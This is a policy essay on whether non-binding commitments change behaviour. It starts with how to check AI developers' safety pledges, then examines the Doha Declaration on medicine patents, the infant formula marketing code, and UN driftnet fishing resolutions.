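A pledge constrains a company if the company loses money by keeping it and would have acted differently without it. To establish that, an outsider would need to know, for each major model, the release date the company planned before testing, the threshold it had already published, the test results and the actual release date. It would also help to know how close the nearest rival was. Apart from the threshold and the actual release date, most of this information is in company files.

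Suppose a developer planned to release a model on 1 March, found in February that the model had crossed a threshold the company had published a year earlier, and delayed the release until June to add safeguards. If there had been no accident or regulatory intervention, and a rival had released a comparable model in April, the delay would be strong evidence that the company had kept its pledge at a commercial cost. A few such cases at different companies would be hard to explain in any other way if developers without a pledge released on schedule after similar results. If companies instead kept raising their thresholds shortly before a model would have crossed them, the sceptics would be right about promises that cost money.

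GPT-6.1 Astra only partly meets this standard, because OpenAI had tightened its requirements after an accident a few months before holding the model back.

Outside assessors could collect the missing facts without exposing trade secrets. A developer could give its auditor its planned release dates and thresholds before training ends. A year after the release, the auditor could publish them along with the test results and any changes the company made to the thresholds in the meantime. The serious-incident reports that some American states now require would add a record of harm, as the law on toxic emissions did for King and Lenox. But a handful of developers each release only a few major models a year, and most releases will never come near a threshold, so gathering enough cases to compare would take several years.

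## How the Doha Declaration changed the use of patent rules on medicines

In the Doha Declaration of 2001, the members of the WTO agreed on what governments could do about expensive medicines under TRIPS. Unlike the pledges that AI developers have signed, it contained no commitments by companies. Over the next fifteen years, dozens of governments bought cheap copies of patented drugs, and some companies lowered their prices or shared their patents when a government threatened to override them. The Declaration probably deserves part of the credit, along with aid money, activists and Indian factories.

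### What TRIPS required and what it left open

Before TRIPS took effect in 1995, each country decided for itself whether to grant patents on medicines, and many developing countries granted none. Local firms there could copy a new drug as soon as they worked out how to make it. TRIPS required members to grant patents of at least 20 years in every field of technology. Developing countries that did not patent medicines, such as India, had until 2005 to start.

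Rich countries wanted these rules inside the WTO because the WTO could authorise trade penalties. According to law professor Frederick Abbott (2025), in *The WTO TRIPS Agreement in the Post-WTO World*, the industries that pushed for TRIPS thought developing countries would be less likely to break their patent commitments if doing so could hurt their exports of crops and raw materials. Health officials mostly had no part in the talks. Most of them learned how TRIPS could affect access to medicines only after governments had adopted it, according to Syam, Munoz and colleagues (2021), in *The Doha Ministerial Declaration on TRIPS and Public Health*.

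TRIPS also gives governments some discretion, through provisions that lawyers call flexibilities. The most important is the compulsory licence, a government's permission to make or use a patented product without the patent holder's consent. Whoever wants the licence must normally first try to reach a deal with the patent holder, who is entitled to adequate payment. A government can skip the negotiation in a national emergency, or when it wants the product for its own non-commercial use, such as in public hospitals. A licence for such use is called a government-use licence.

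In parallel importing, a trader buys the patent holder's own pills in a country where they are cheap and resells them, without the company's permission, in a country where they are expensive. Whether this is legal depends on whether the importing country's law treats the company's rights over a pack as exhausted once it has sold that pack anywhere in the world.

### Why governments hesitated

In 1997 South Africa passed a law that would have made it easier to import cheaper medicines. Thirty-nine drug companies sued the government to stop it, and the United States put trade pressure on South Africa over it. Activists around the world took the government's side, the companies dropped their case in April 2001, and Washington announced a softer policy. The United States had also begun a WTO case against Brazil over a law that allowed compulsory licences when a patent holder did not make its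 product in Brazil. It withdrew that case a few months after the companies dropped theirs.

The patent holders' side dropped both cases, so neither produced a ruling on how far a government could go in limiting patent rights. Health ministers elsewhere could see that the companies had backed down, but also that South Africa had spent three years in court while AIDS spread.

The agencies that bought medicines for African governments had the same problem on a smaller scale. Patent holders threatened some of them with legal action for supplying generic HIV drugs, which are copies made by other companies. The agencies and their suppliers wanted an assurance that the purchases could continue.

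### The road to Doha

In 2000 the patent holders charged more than $10,000 a year per patient for the combination of drugs that keeps people with HIV alive. In February 2001 Cipla, an Indian manufacturer, offered it for about $350. After that, the patent holders could hardly argue that their price reflected the cost of making the pills, though they could still argue that it paid for research.

UN bodies had already taken up the question. In 1999 the World Health Assembly, through which governments direct the World Health Organization (WHO), urged member states to make public health interests "paramount" in their drug policies. In August 2000 a UN expert body on human rights warned of conflicts between TRIPS and human rights. In April 2001 the UN Commission on Human Rights passed a resolution on access to medication in pandemics by 52 votes to none, with the United States abstaining. These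 statements were not binding, but they made it awkward for a government to treat the subject as purely commercial.

The same month, the African Group proposed a special session on medicines, which the council that oversees TRIPS held in June. In September, African and other developing countries presented a draft declaration. Developed countries replied that patents serve public health by funding the development of new drugs.

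In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. The German company Bayer held the patent on Cipro, the best-known antibiotic for anthrax. Canada's health ministry ordered a generic version before backing down, and the American health secretary threatened to buy generics unless Bayer charged less. Bayer cut its price to the US government from $1.77 a tablet to 95 cents. Three weeks later, ministers met in Doha, where American negotiators had come to argue for strict limits on what poorer countries could do about a far deadlier disease. Nobody can measure how the Cipro dispute affected the talks.

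The draft that went to the ministers still contained unresolved disagreements. In the version that the Norwegian government published as *Tripstekst til ministererklæringen fra WTO-møtet i Doha*, even the title had two alternatives in brackets, "Access to Medicines" and "Public Health". The ministers chose the second, broader phrase. The United States also failed to confine the text to HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Ministers from the WTO's 142 members agreed on the wording after an all-night session, according to Lewis, a reporter for the science news site SciDev.Net, who adds that failure to agree had threatened the outcome of the whole meeting.

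### What ministers agreed, paragraph by paragraph

Syam and colleagues list what developing countries had asked for. The WTO's *Doha Declaration* (2001) gave them some of it.

| Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Nothing in TRIPS "shall prevent" measures to protect public health | TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" them |
| Each country chooses its own rules on parallel imports | Accepted |
| A country may license a factory to make drugs for export to another country that needs them | Postponed, with a deadline of the end of 2002 |
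| A longer transition for developing and least developed countries | Least developed countries only, for medicines, until 2016 |
| Authorities may use or disclose confidential information in the public interest | Omitted |
| No sanctions, or threats of sanctions, against countries that use their options | Omitted |
| Utmost restraint in bringing disputes over health measures | Omitted |

In paragraph 4, ministers agreed on the general principle that governments "can and should" interpret TRIPS in a way that supports their right to protect public health and, in particular, to promote access to medicines for all. They also reaffirmed their commitment to TRIPS. The proposed "shall prevent" might have worked as an exception that overrode the patent rules. The adopted wording was presented only as a description of what TRIPS already meant, but it still helped a government facing a complaint, because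 the countries most likely to complain had agreed to it. It also covers every right in TRIPS and every disease, so a government can cite it on confidential test data as well as patents.

Paragraph 5 deals with particular flexibilities:

- Under 5(a), TRIPS must be read in the light of its own objectives and principles, which include social welfare and public health.
- Under 5(b), each member may grant compulsory licences and is free to decide on what grounds. This disposed of the argument that a country could license a drug only in an emergency.
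- Under 5(c), each member decides for itself what counts as a national emergency, and ministers accepted that epidemics such as HIV/AIDS can be one. An emergency lets a government skip the negotiation with the patent holder. Syam and colleagues add that if another country disputes the emergency at the WTO, it has the burden of proof.
- Under 5(d), each member may set its own rules on parallel imports "without challenge", provided it doesn't discriminate between other members.

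In paragraph 6, ministers acknowledged a problem they couldn't solve at the meeting. TRIPS required factories working under a compulsory licence to supply mainly their own domestic market, so a country with no drug industry could issue a licence and find no manufacturer able to use it. *Implications of the Doha Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health*, a paper written for the WHO, points out that such a country could import only from places where the drug had no patent or the patent had expired. There would be fewer such places after 2005, when India and others had to start granting patents on medicines. Ministers told the TRIPS council to find "an expeditious solution" by the end of 2002.

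Paragraph 7 went beyond interpretation by freeing the least developed countries from any duty to grant or enforce patents on medicines, or to protect confidential test data on them, until 2016. The TRIPS council carried this out in a decision of 27 June 2002, which the UK Parliament's *Select Committee on Intergovernmental Organisations Written Evidence* reproduces. WTO members later extended the exemption to 2033. The freedom not to enforce patents mattered because some of these countries already had patents in force.

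BioCentury's *TRIPS deal* (2001), a trade press article published five days after the vote, called the victory "mostly symbolic" and reported that industry watchers thought the drug companies had "dodged a bullet". It also said that ministers had worded the text to give developing countries "cover" for compulsory licences. That cover may have been worth more to them than a change in the rules, since fear had kept them from using the rules that already existed.

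### Whether the Declaration is law

The American trade representative's office described the Doha text as a political declaration. In *The Legal Status of the Doha Declarations* (2002), the trade lawyer Steve Charnovitz concluded that this was one of two defensible readings. The text could be a political statement or moral commitment by trade ministers, much like a G7 communiqué. Or it could be part of WTO decision-making, in which case ministers were using their authority to set WTO policy and perhaps even to make secondary law.

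In *The Legal Status of the Doha Declaration on TRIPS and Public Health*, James Gathii (2002) examined the declaration under the Vienna Convention's rule on later agreements between a treaty's parties. On this approach, what the document is called matters less than whether the members agreed on a point of interpretation.

In June 2018, a WTO panel used the Doha Declaration to interpret TRIPS in a case about cigarettes. Australia had banned logos and distinctive branding from tobacco packaging. Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia complained that this broke the TRIPS rule against "unjustifiably" hampering the use of a trademark. The panel ruled for Australia, and found that paragraph 5 of the Declaration could count as a later agreement under the Vienna Convention. KEI's *WTO panel finds 2001 Doha Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement*, a note by a nonprofit that campaigns for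 access to medicines, reproduces the reasoning. All members had adopted the Declaration by consensus, at the WTO's highest level and after TRIPS. Its terms expressed an agreement on how to interpret every provision of TRIPS, so it applied to trademarks as well as drug patents.

Honduras appealed, arguing that the Declaration concerned patents and medicines, not trademarks. Australia answered that the Declaration's status did not matter because Article 8 of TRIPS already allowed health measures. The United States, which took part as a third party, suggested that the appeal judges not rule on the issue.

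KEI's *While a major victory for Australia and public health* (2020) quotes the Appellate Body's report, which upheld Australia's win and found no error in the panel's approach "regardless of the legal status of the Doha Declaration". The judges noted that the panel had based its view on the text of TRIPS and had used the Declaration only to confirm it. The panel's finding on the Declaration's legal status therefore stands, but without the Appellate Body's endorsement. KEI expected the report to be the Appellate Body's last for the foreseeable future, so the question may stay open for a long time.

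This uncertainty has probably mattered less than lawyers feared. No government has taken another to a WTO panel over a compulsory licence on a medicine since 2001. The Declaration's users have mostly been officials in ministries and purchasing offices, who need a text that a supplier's lawyers will accept but can manage without a panel ruling.

### What governments did after 2001

For years most people thought governments had hardly used the flexibilities. The fullest published database listed 34 potential compulsory licences in 26 countries. Ellen 't Hoen, a lawyer who had campaigned on access to medicines, looked instead at the files of agencies that buy drugs in bulk, such as UNICEF. According to Medicines Law & Policy's *New Database Documents the Power of TRIPS Flexibilities*, her count grew from 72 cases in 2009 to 117 in 2016.

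The most complete study is *Medicine procurement and the use of flexibilities* ('t Hoen, Veraldi and colleagues, 2018). It covers 2001 to 2016 and found 176 cases in 89 countries, 164 of them documented in primary sources such as licences and letters to suppliers.

| Measure | Cases |
|---|---|
| Government-use licence | 52 |
| Compulsory licence of the ordinary kind | 48 |
| Exemption for least developed countries (paragraph 7) | 40 |
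| Statement to the supplier that no relevant patent existed | 26 |
| Import permit that didn't mention patents | 6 |
| Exception for research | 3 |
| Parallel import | 1 |

Governments used the flexibilities somewhat fewer than the 176 times that people, including Syam and colleagues, often quote. By the study's own classification, 32 of those cases were statements or import permits that didn't involve a TRIPS flexibility. A case could also be an announcement or an application that came to nothing. Governments carried out 81 of the 100 licences of both kinds.

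Many officials seem to have used the Declaration loosely. In 22 of the 26 cases in which a government told its supplier that no relevant patent existed, there was one. All of those purchases were of HIV drugs. Twenty-eight countries claimed the exemption for least developed countries, but six of them were not entitled to it, or didn't need it because they weren't WTO members. The suppliers shipped the medicines anyway, because they needed a signed document and governments were willing to provide one after Doha.

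Most of this happened quietly, through ordinary purchasing, and it peaked between 2004 and 2008. By 2008, generics made up 95% by volume of the HIV drugs that international donors paid for. In 2016, 93% of people taking HIV drugs used generics.

### How a text that bound no company could move prices

A government's power to license a patent gives it bargaining leverage only if the company believes the government would use it. Suppose a company sells an HIV drug for $1,000 per patient a year and a generic maker would supply it for $300. With 100,000 patients, a licence would save the government $70 million a year, ignoring the small royalty it would owe. But officials fear that the company's home country would retaliate with trade measures that would cost them $200 million.

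If they put the chance of retaliation at 50%, the expected loss is $100 million and the licence isn't worth issuing. The company can do the same sum, so it keeps its price. Now suppose that the home country has signed a declaration accepting that such licences are legal, and officials cut their estimate to 20%. The expected loss drops to $40 million, and the licence is worth $30 million to them. The company now has reason to offer a price a little below $700, which saves the government slightly more than $30 million and carries no risk. In general the threat is credible if

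*S > q × R*

where *S* is the saving from a licence, *q* the chance of retaliation and *R* its cost. The Declaration worked on *q*.

In this example the price falls by about $300 and the government never issues a licence, so a count of licences would miss the whole effect. The 't Hoen study provides some direct evidence that this happens. Of the 19 licences in the study that governments did not carry out, six ended because the patent holder cut its price or donated the drug, and five because it agreed to let a generic maker supply the country. 't Hoen and colleagues also report that when companies licensed their HIV patents voluntarily, they often did so in response to the threat of a compulsory licence. Bayer's retreat over Cipro followed the same pattern before the Declaration, but the United States made that threat, so American trade sanctions were not a risk.

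This is quite different from the two-developer game, in which a promise fails because nobody can punish the developer that breaks it. The governments at Doha could already hurt the company by ending its monopoly in their country, but they needed to be able to do so safely.

### How much of the change the Declaration caused

The biggest fall in the price of HIV treatment, from above $10,000 to about $350, happened nine months before ministers met at Doha. Cipla could offer the lower price because India did not yet patent medicines, not because of any declaration. 't Hoen and colleagues themselves write that increased funding for HIV treatment "largely explains" the rise in the use of patent flexibilities after 2003. The Global Fund, which pays for the treatment of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and the American government's AIDS programme gave poor countries money to buy drugs, and a licence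 is no use to a country that can't afford the generic.

Their study also starts in 2001, so it can't show whether governments used these powers more often than before. The United States and several European governments had already routinely used patents on medicines without the patent holders' consent in the 1960s and 1970s.

The best evidence against a large independent effect of the Declaration is the pattern by disease. The Declaration applies to every illness, yet 137 of the 176 cases involved HIV and related diseases, and only 12 involved cancer. If legal clarity had been enough, countries would probably have issued more licences for expensive cancer drugs, especially middle-income countries that could pay for generics. HIV had donors, a worldwide movement and a ready supply of Indian generics, while cancer had much less of each.

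But the money and the law were linked causes. The Global Fund encouraged countries to use TRIPS and the flexibilities in the Doha Declaration to get the lowest price, and the World Bank published guidance on how to do it. Without a text like the Declaration, donors would have been paying for purchases that patent holders called illegal, and agencies had already received threats. 't Hoen and colleagues think that the Declaration gave suppliers an important part of the assurance they wanted. The 40 uses of the exemption for least developed countries also depended on paragraph 7 of the Declaration. The ordinary licences did not depend on paragraph 5 in the same way, because TRIPS had allowed compulsory licences from the start.

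The Declaration most plausibly removed an obstacle for governments that already had the money, the supplier and the will to buy. The data can't show how many purchases would have gone ahead without it. After 2008 the use of flexibilities for HIV declined, mainly because voluntary licences became common. From 2010 the Medicines Patent Pool, which negotiates such licences on behalf of many countries, made most threats by individual governments to issue compulsory licences unnecessary. The data also can't show whether companies would have joined the pool if compulsory licences had remained risky for governments.

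### The export system that almost nobody used

Members did not agree on the solution that ministers had asked for in paragraph 6 until August 2003. Developing countries wanted a simple right to manufacture for export. The United States wanted to limit the system to grave crises such as HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, with safeguards against diverting the drugs elsewhere. The compromise covered all diseases but imposed many conditions. It became a permanent part of TRIPS in 2017 as Article 31bis.

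A country that wants to use the WTO system for importing medicines made under compulsory licence must tell the WTO which drug it needs and how much. It must also find a foreign manufacturer. The manufacturer has to try to negotiate with the patent holder, then apply for a compulsory licence at home that names the destination and the quantity. It must give the product special packaging, and a different colour or shape where possible, and publish details of each shipment. If more patients need the drug than expected, the country and the manufacturer must repeat the process. If fewer do, the country generally can't pass the surplus on to a neighbour. The patent holder can also offer the drug cheaply or free at any point, in which case the manufacturer has wasted its effort.

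Syam and colleagues found one completed use, which came before the amendment took effect. Rwanda bought HIV medicine for 21,000 patients from Apotex, a Canadian company, in a process that took almost 27 months. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Bolivia told the WTO that it wanted vaccines, and a Canadian company was willing to make the Johnson & Johnson one, but Canada had not given permission by November 2021.

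They blame the rules and reject the argument that countries did not need the system. Their position is doubtful for HIV drugs, since buyers could get most of what they wanted from India, first as unpatented drugs and later under voluntary licences. The vaccine case supports them better. Both explanations could be true, and in either case a company has little reason to fear a threat that takes more than two years to carry out.

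### Pressure after Doha

Developing countries had asked for a promise that they wouldn't face sanctions, but the Declaration didn't include one. In 2006 Thailand authorised generic versions of the HIV drug efavirenz, and the United States demanded that it revoke the licence and negotiate with Merck. When Thailand licensed the HIV drug Kaletra in 2007, the patent holder, Abbott Laboratories, withheld its new medicines from the Thai market. A government's estimate of *R* therefore has to include retaliation by patent holders, which the Declaration doesn't address.

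After India issued a compulsory licence for the cancer drug Nexavar in 2012, the US trade representative's office opened a special review of the country. When Colombia considered a licence for the cancer drug imatinib in 2016, American officials threatened to withdraw US funding for the country's peace process, and Switzerland also pressed the government. Rich countries have issued such licences with far less trouble. Germany's federal court granted one for an HIV drug in 2017, and Israel issued one for Kaletra in 2020.

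Most of the licences in the 't Hoen study went ahead, so these cases don't show that pressure usually worked. But most of those licences were also quiet purchases of HIV drugs, which American aid was helping to pay for. The disputes that drew threats mainly involved middle-income countries with profitable markets, where the company had more to lose and its government had more reason to step in.

Trade agreements have also limited governments' freedom to use the Declaration. TRIPS sets minimum standards, and the United States, the European Union and the European Free Trade Association have negotiated stricter terms with individual partners. Some agreements extend patents to make up for delays in approving a drug. Others prevent regulators from relying on the original company's trial data to approve a generic for several years, or forbid them to register a generic while a patent is in force.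 A compulsory licence removes only the patent barrier, so a government can license a drug, find a manufacturer and still be unable to put the drug on sale. Some of these agreements affirm the importance of the Doha Declaration, but that helps little if another clause prevents governments from using it.

Most developing countries have also not made full use of the Declaration. It did not change any national law, and many parliaments never wrote the full set of flexibilities into theirs. Only 33 developing and least developed countries had adopted the broad rule that allows parallel imports from anywhere, according to a survey by the WHO and the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries.

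Governments have continued to argue over whether UN texts should mention the Doha Declaration. The Sustainable Development Goals of 2015 cite it in their target on access to medicines. In 2018, while the tobacco case was under way, states argued over whether to cite it in a UN declaration on diseases such as cancer and diabetes. The same year, American negotiators tried to keep it out of a declaration on tuberculosis, but the reference was restored after South Africa objected. Such a reference adds nothing to anyone's legal rights, but a country that licenses a cancer drug would like to be able to cite a recent text in which every government accepted that the Declaration covers cancer, and the United States would prefer that no such text exist.

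### The COVID-19 decision

In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend several kinds of intellectual property protection, including patents and trade secrets, for everything needed to fight COVID-19. The European Union, which had often opposed compulsory licences in developing countries, now argued that they were the right tool for the pandemic.

Compulsory licences are less useful for vaccines than for pills. A chemist can usually work out how to copy a pill from the patent and the pill itself, but a factory copying a vaccine also needs cell lines, process details and experienced staff, most of which a company can keep secret. A compulsory licence permits the use of an invention but doesn't give the licensee a right to be taught how to make it. In September 2021, Brazil tried to address this with a bill that would have required patent holders to share their know-how.

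WTO members reached a decision in June 2022, twenty months after the request. It covered only vaccine patents, for five years, and mainly made it easier for developing countries to export what they produced under a compulsory licence. Members postponed a decision on tests and treatments and never reached one. By the time of the June decision, the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, had already stopped producing its COVID-19 vaccine for lack of orders.

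Frederick Abbott thinks that the WTO is becoming an afterthought, while the standards in TRIPS live on in national laws and other trade agreements. If he is right, the Declaration may protect governments less, because it works by showing that a licence is legal under WTO rules, and that matters less when the other side can retaliate without a WTO ruling. Under the trade agreement that the United States and Malaysia signed in October 2025, a party that thinks the other has broken the terms can act under its own domestic law, and either can leave on 180 days' notice. A health ministry in that position has to base its estimate of *q* on the political climate in Washington.

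## Non-binding texts on infant formula, driftnet fishing and food standards

The Doha Declaration helped governments that could already hurt a drug company by ending its monopoly. Governments have adopted other non-binding texts against strong commercial interests, but the means of enforcing them have varied widely. When the World Health Assembly recommended in 1981 that companies stop advertising infant formula, it left any penalty to each country's legislators. The United States backed the UN General Assembly's resolutions against driftnet fishing by threatening to restrict imports. The food standards of the Codex Alimentarius Commission had almost no means of enforcement until 1995, when new WTO agreements let governments cite them in trade disputes.

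### The infant formula code

In the 1970s campaigners accused Nestlé, the Swiss food company, of discouraging mothers from breastfeeding, particularly in developing countries. A mother's milk dries up if she stops nursing, so a company that hands out free formula in a maternity ward may gain a customer for months. Where families mix the formula with unsafe water, or dilute it too much to save money, babies fall ill. American campaigners began a boycott of Nestlé in 1977, and a meeting in October 1979 recommended an international code.

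According to the Baby Friendly Hospital Initiative Hong Kong Association's *International Code of Marketing of Breastmilk Substitutes*, the drafters consulted everyone represented at that meeting. WHO's Executive Board endorsed the fourth draft in January 1981 and unanimously proposed that the Assembly adopt it as a recommendation. A stronger option was available, because WHO's constitution lets the Assembly adopt regulations on some subjects, and these bind every member that does not opt out in time.

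The Assembly adopted the Code on 21 May 1981 by 118 votes to 1, with Argentina, Japan and South Korea abstaining, according to a note to WHO's *Assembly Resolution on a Code of Marketing of Breastmilk Substitutes* (1981). The United States cast the only vote against. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (1)* (1981), printed the same day, gives 93 votes to 3 with nine abstentions, probably from an earlier committee vote. Chad and Bangladesh voted with the United States in that count, but only to protest that voting had begun after few of the 50 countries wishing to speak had spoken. The Reagan administration argued that a ban on advertising conflicted with free speech. Two senior officials of the American aid agency resigned over the administration's position.

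The Code covers infant formula, other products sold to replace breast milk, and bottles and teats. Its main provisions for companies are these:

- They should not advertise or promote these products to the public, or give samples to mothers.
- Their marketing staff should not seek contact with pregnant women or mothers of young children.
- They should not offer gifts or money to health workers to promote the products.
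- They should not pay sales staff bonuses based on how much formula they sell.
- Their formula labels should carry no pictures of infants and nothing else that idealises formula.

Companies may still sell formula. WHO (2017) explains that substitutes "should be available when needed, but not be promoted". The reason, according to the preamble to the *International Code of Marketing of Breast Milk Substitutes*, is that infants are so vulnerable that usual marketing practices are unsuitable for these products. The preamble also presents the articles as "recommended as a basis for action", so governments had no duty to pass a law.

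Article 11 also makes manufacturers responsible for conforming to the Code whether or not a government has acted on it. The Code is therefore a rare case of a government-written text that sets out companies' duties directly, much like the codes of conduct that governments have since drawn up for AI developers.

### How far the Code became law

More governments have legislated over time, but few have put most of the Code into law. The counts for 2011 and 2016 come from Down To Earth. For 2024, the first figure comes from Dairy Business MEA's *WHO report highlights gaps in implementation of Breast-Milk Substitute marketing regulations* (2024) and the second from WHO and UNICEF's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2024).

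| Year of count | Countries with any legal measure, out of 194 | Countries in the strongest category |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 103 | 37 |
| 2016 | 135 | 39 |
| 2024 | 146 | 33 |

WHO changed how it rates countries after 2016, so the fall in the last column does not mean that six countries weakened their laws. It now scores each country out of 100 and calls a law "substantially aligned" with the Code at 75 or more. The 146 countries with some legal limit on formula marketing account for 91% of the world's births, but most of those limits have large gaps.

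Forty-eight countries, including the United States, had no legal measure in 2024. The Global Breastfeeding Collective's *Global Breastfeeding Scorecard, 2025* (2025) still put the share of substantially aligned countries at 17%. In February 2026, according to WHO Western Pacific's *Breastfeeding for a sustainable start in life* (2026), eight countries in the region had substantially aligned laws, three had moderately aligned laws, seven had some provisions and ten had none. Some of the region's recent improvement came from countries finding older laws that earlier counts had missed. WHO classes countries with only a voluntary agreement with their formula companies as having "no legal measures".

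The Global Breastfeeding Collective's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2024) highlights cases in which manufacturers interfered with efforts to write or strengthen laws on formula marketing. Companies now promote formula mostly online, but fewer than 20% of countries explicitly prohibit this, according to the Collective's *Regulating Digital Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes*.

### What formula companies did

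In 2022 WHO and UNICEF published a survey of 8,500 parents in eight countries. More than half reported seeing formula marketing, much of it in breach of the Code, according to TRT World's *Baby formula milk makers still using 'unethical' marketing techniques*. Among the women surveyed, the share was 97% in China, 92% in Vietnam and 84% in the United Kingdom. More than a third of women across the eight countries said a health worker had recommended a particular brand. Executives had set up or joined mothers' groups on messaging apps, and some companies offered health workers commission on sales.

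The United Kingdom's partial ban on advertising infant formula covers milk for babies under six months but not "follow-on" milk for older babies, which companies sell in very similar packaging. A company can therefore legally advertise its brand to parents, who may then buy its formula for younger babies.

The companies' trade association, the International Special Dietary Foods Industries, said in response to the survey that its members complied with all laws and regulations in the countries where they operate (Taipei Times, 2022). That may well be true, but Devex reported that seven out of eight countries had loopholes in their laws at the time, so a company could obey every law and still ignore much of the Code. The association used national law as the standard, although under Article 11 companies should meet the Code regardless of what governments have done.

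Companies vary in how closely they follow the Code. In 2021 the Access to Nutrition Initiative, which rates food companies, found Danone's marketing 68% in line with the Code and Nestlé's 57%. Feihe, Mengniu and Yili, three of the leading companies in China, scored zero. One plausible reason for the gap is that Danone and Nestlé deal with European campaigners and investors who know the Code well, while the Chinese companies mostly don't.

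The Nestlé boycott is more direct evidence that customers can enforce such a text. The organisers suspended it in 1984 after the company agreed to follow the Code in developing countries, then resumed it in 1988, accusing Nestlé of supplying hospitals with free formula. With the Code, the organisers could make a clear demand that Nestlé could meet to end the boycott. But the agreement lasted only four years, and the company's later scores suggest that the pressure produced only partial compliance.

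Formula sales meanwhile more than doubled between 2005 and 2019, from 3.5 to 7.4 kilograms per child, and the industry was worth about $55 billion a year by 2022. China accounts for a third of the total. Rising incomes, city life and changes in women's work would have raised sales under any marketing rules. *The political economy of infant and young child feeding* describes the shift from breast milk to formula as a century and a half old.

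Breastfeeding increased over much of the same period. The share of babies under six months fed only breast milk rose from about 37% in 2012 to over 47% in 2026, according to allAfrica's *Mothers Still Lack Support to Breastfeed, UN Warns*. Both trends can occur together, partly because companies have expanded sales of milk for toddlers.

Countries with stronger laws have higher breastfeeding rates. PMNCH's *World Breastfeeding Week* (2026), published by a health partnership that WHO hosts, reports that exclusive breastfeeding averages 54% in countries whose laws are substantially aligned with the Code and 24% in countries with no such laws. WHO's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2026) also reports an association between stronger laws and breastfeeding. WHO does not count voluntary agreements as law, so the 24% average includes countries that chose to rely on companies' promises.

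The law can't explain the whole 30-point gap. A government that cares enough to restrict formula probably also pays for counselling, which raised exclusive breastfeeding by 58% in the 16 studies that PMNCH cites. Paid maternity leave is associated with a 52% increase. Causation may also run the other way, because a country where few mothers buy formula has a smaller industry to lobby against a law.

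Comparing India and China is more informative, though two countries are too few to show whether stricter law reduces formula sales. India made breaches of its formula marketing law a crime in 1992, and its sales per child are still a small fraction of China's. China had weaker rules and repealed the main ones in 2017. But China is also much richer, and a 2008 scandal over contaminated domestic formula increased demand for foreign brands, not for breastfeeding.

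### Guatemala, Gerber and trade pressure

In 1983 Guatemala passed a law based on the Code that banned pictures of babies on the labels of food for young children. Gerber, an American baby food company, refused to remove its trademark, a drawing of a baby's face. It argued that its trademark rights came first and warned Guatemala of a complaint under world trade rules. According to campaigners, American officials also raised the possibility that Guatemala would lose trade preferences. In 1995 Guatemala's Supreme Court ruled that the law did not apply to imported products, so Gerber kept its label.

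Nobody ever filed the trade complaint, and it would have been weak. As a developing country, Guatemala didn't have to apply most of TRIPS until 2000, and Australia's later victory in the dispute over cigarette branding suggests that Guatemala could have defended the ban even after that. But Guatemala sold a large share of its exports to the United States. As in the medicines example, it had to weigh a health benefit against *q × R*, the chance of retaliation times its cost. The United States had voted against the Code, so there was no agreed text to lower *q*.

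Trade pressure continued at the World Health Assembly in May 2018, where governments considered a resolution to promote breastfeeding and limit misleading marketing of substitutes (Snopes 2018). Longwoods' *US Opposition to Breast-Feeding Resolution Stuns World Health Officials* summarises a New York Times report that the American delegation sided with formula manufacturers and upended the talks. The newspaper reported that American diplomats had threatened Ecuador, which planned to sponsor the resolution, with trade measures and the loss of military help. Ecuador withdrew, Russia sponsored the text instead, and the Assembly adopted most of it. President Trump's public explanation was that the United States supported breastfeeding but did not want women denied access to formula.

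The American news organisation ProPublica reported in 2024 that US officials had also objected to a Thai bill against formula promotion. The law Thailand passed in 2017 left companies largely free to advertise milk for toddlers. Other governments have raised similar objections in WTO committees, so a country that puts more of the Code into law may have to defend each addition. The strongest outside pressure in this case has therefore been against complying with the Code.

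### The driftnet resolutions

A driftnet hangs from floats and catches whatever swims into it. By the late 1980s several hundred boats from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were fishing for squid in the North Pacific with nylon nets, often 50 kilometres long, left in the water overnight. Others used driftnets for tuna in the South Pacific. The nets also killed dolphins, seabirds, turtles, sharks, and salmon that American and Canadian fishermen expected to catch when the fish returned to their rivers.

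On the high seas, beyond any country's fishing zone, normally only a boat's own government can stop it from fishing. As in the two-developer game, the fleets' governments had little reason to act alone, since the other fleets would have taken the squid.

In December 1989 the General Assembly adopted resolution 44/225, which recommended a moratorium on large driftnets on the high seas by 30 June 1992, and a year earlier in the South Pacific. Driftnet fishing could continue in a region if scientific analysis showed that conservation measures there would prevent unacceptable harm. The month before the resolution, South Pacific governments had signed a binding treaty in Wellington against long driftnets.

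Resolution 46/215, adopted in December 1991, removed the exception and changed the date. Fleets were to halve their fishing effort by 30 June 1992 and stop entirely by 31 December 1992. The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote. Neither contained a penalty, but governments and outside observers could hardly misread the 1992 deadlines.

The penalty came from the United States, where the Pelly Amendment of 1971 let the president ban fish imports from a country that undermined international fishing conservation. In 1987 Congress told the government to negotiate with driftnetting countries for observers on their boats, and threatened to use the Pelly procedure against any that refused. By 1989 all three had agreed. The observers counted thousands of dolphins and seabirds caught in the nets, which made it much harder to claim that the damage was small.

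The High Seas Driftnet Fisheries Enforcement Act of November 1992 then left the president much less discretion:

1. The Commerce Department identifies countries whose boats use large driftnets on the high seas, and the United States closes its ports to those boats.
2. The president must begin talks with such a country within 30 days.
3. If the country has not agreed within 90 days to end the practice, the president must ban imports of its fish, fish products and sport-fishing equipment.
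4. If that does not work within six months, the president may extend the ban to other goods.

A US ban on its fish could cost a country far more than its driftnets earned. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet brings in $200 million a year and the country sells $500 million of fish to the United States. If officials put the chance of a ban at 50%, the expected loss from letting the fleet continue is $250 million, so it pays to stop. At 30%, the expected loss is $150 million and the fleet keeps fishing. The driftnet resolution and the statute raised the chance of retaliation, whereas the Doha Declaration had lowered it.

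The date agreed at the UN also helped Washington justify such bans, which were legally doubtful. In 1991 a panel under the trade agreement that preceded the WTO ruled against an American ban on Mexican tuna because the ban was based on how Mexican boats fished outside American waters. An import ban over driftnet fishing would have faced the same objection, but no government brought a case.

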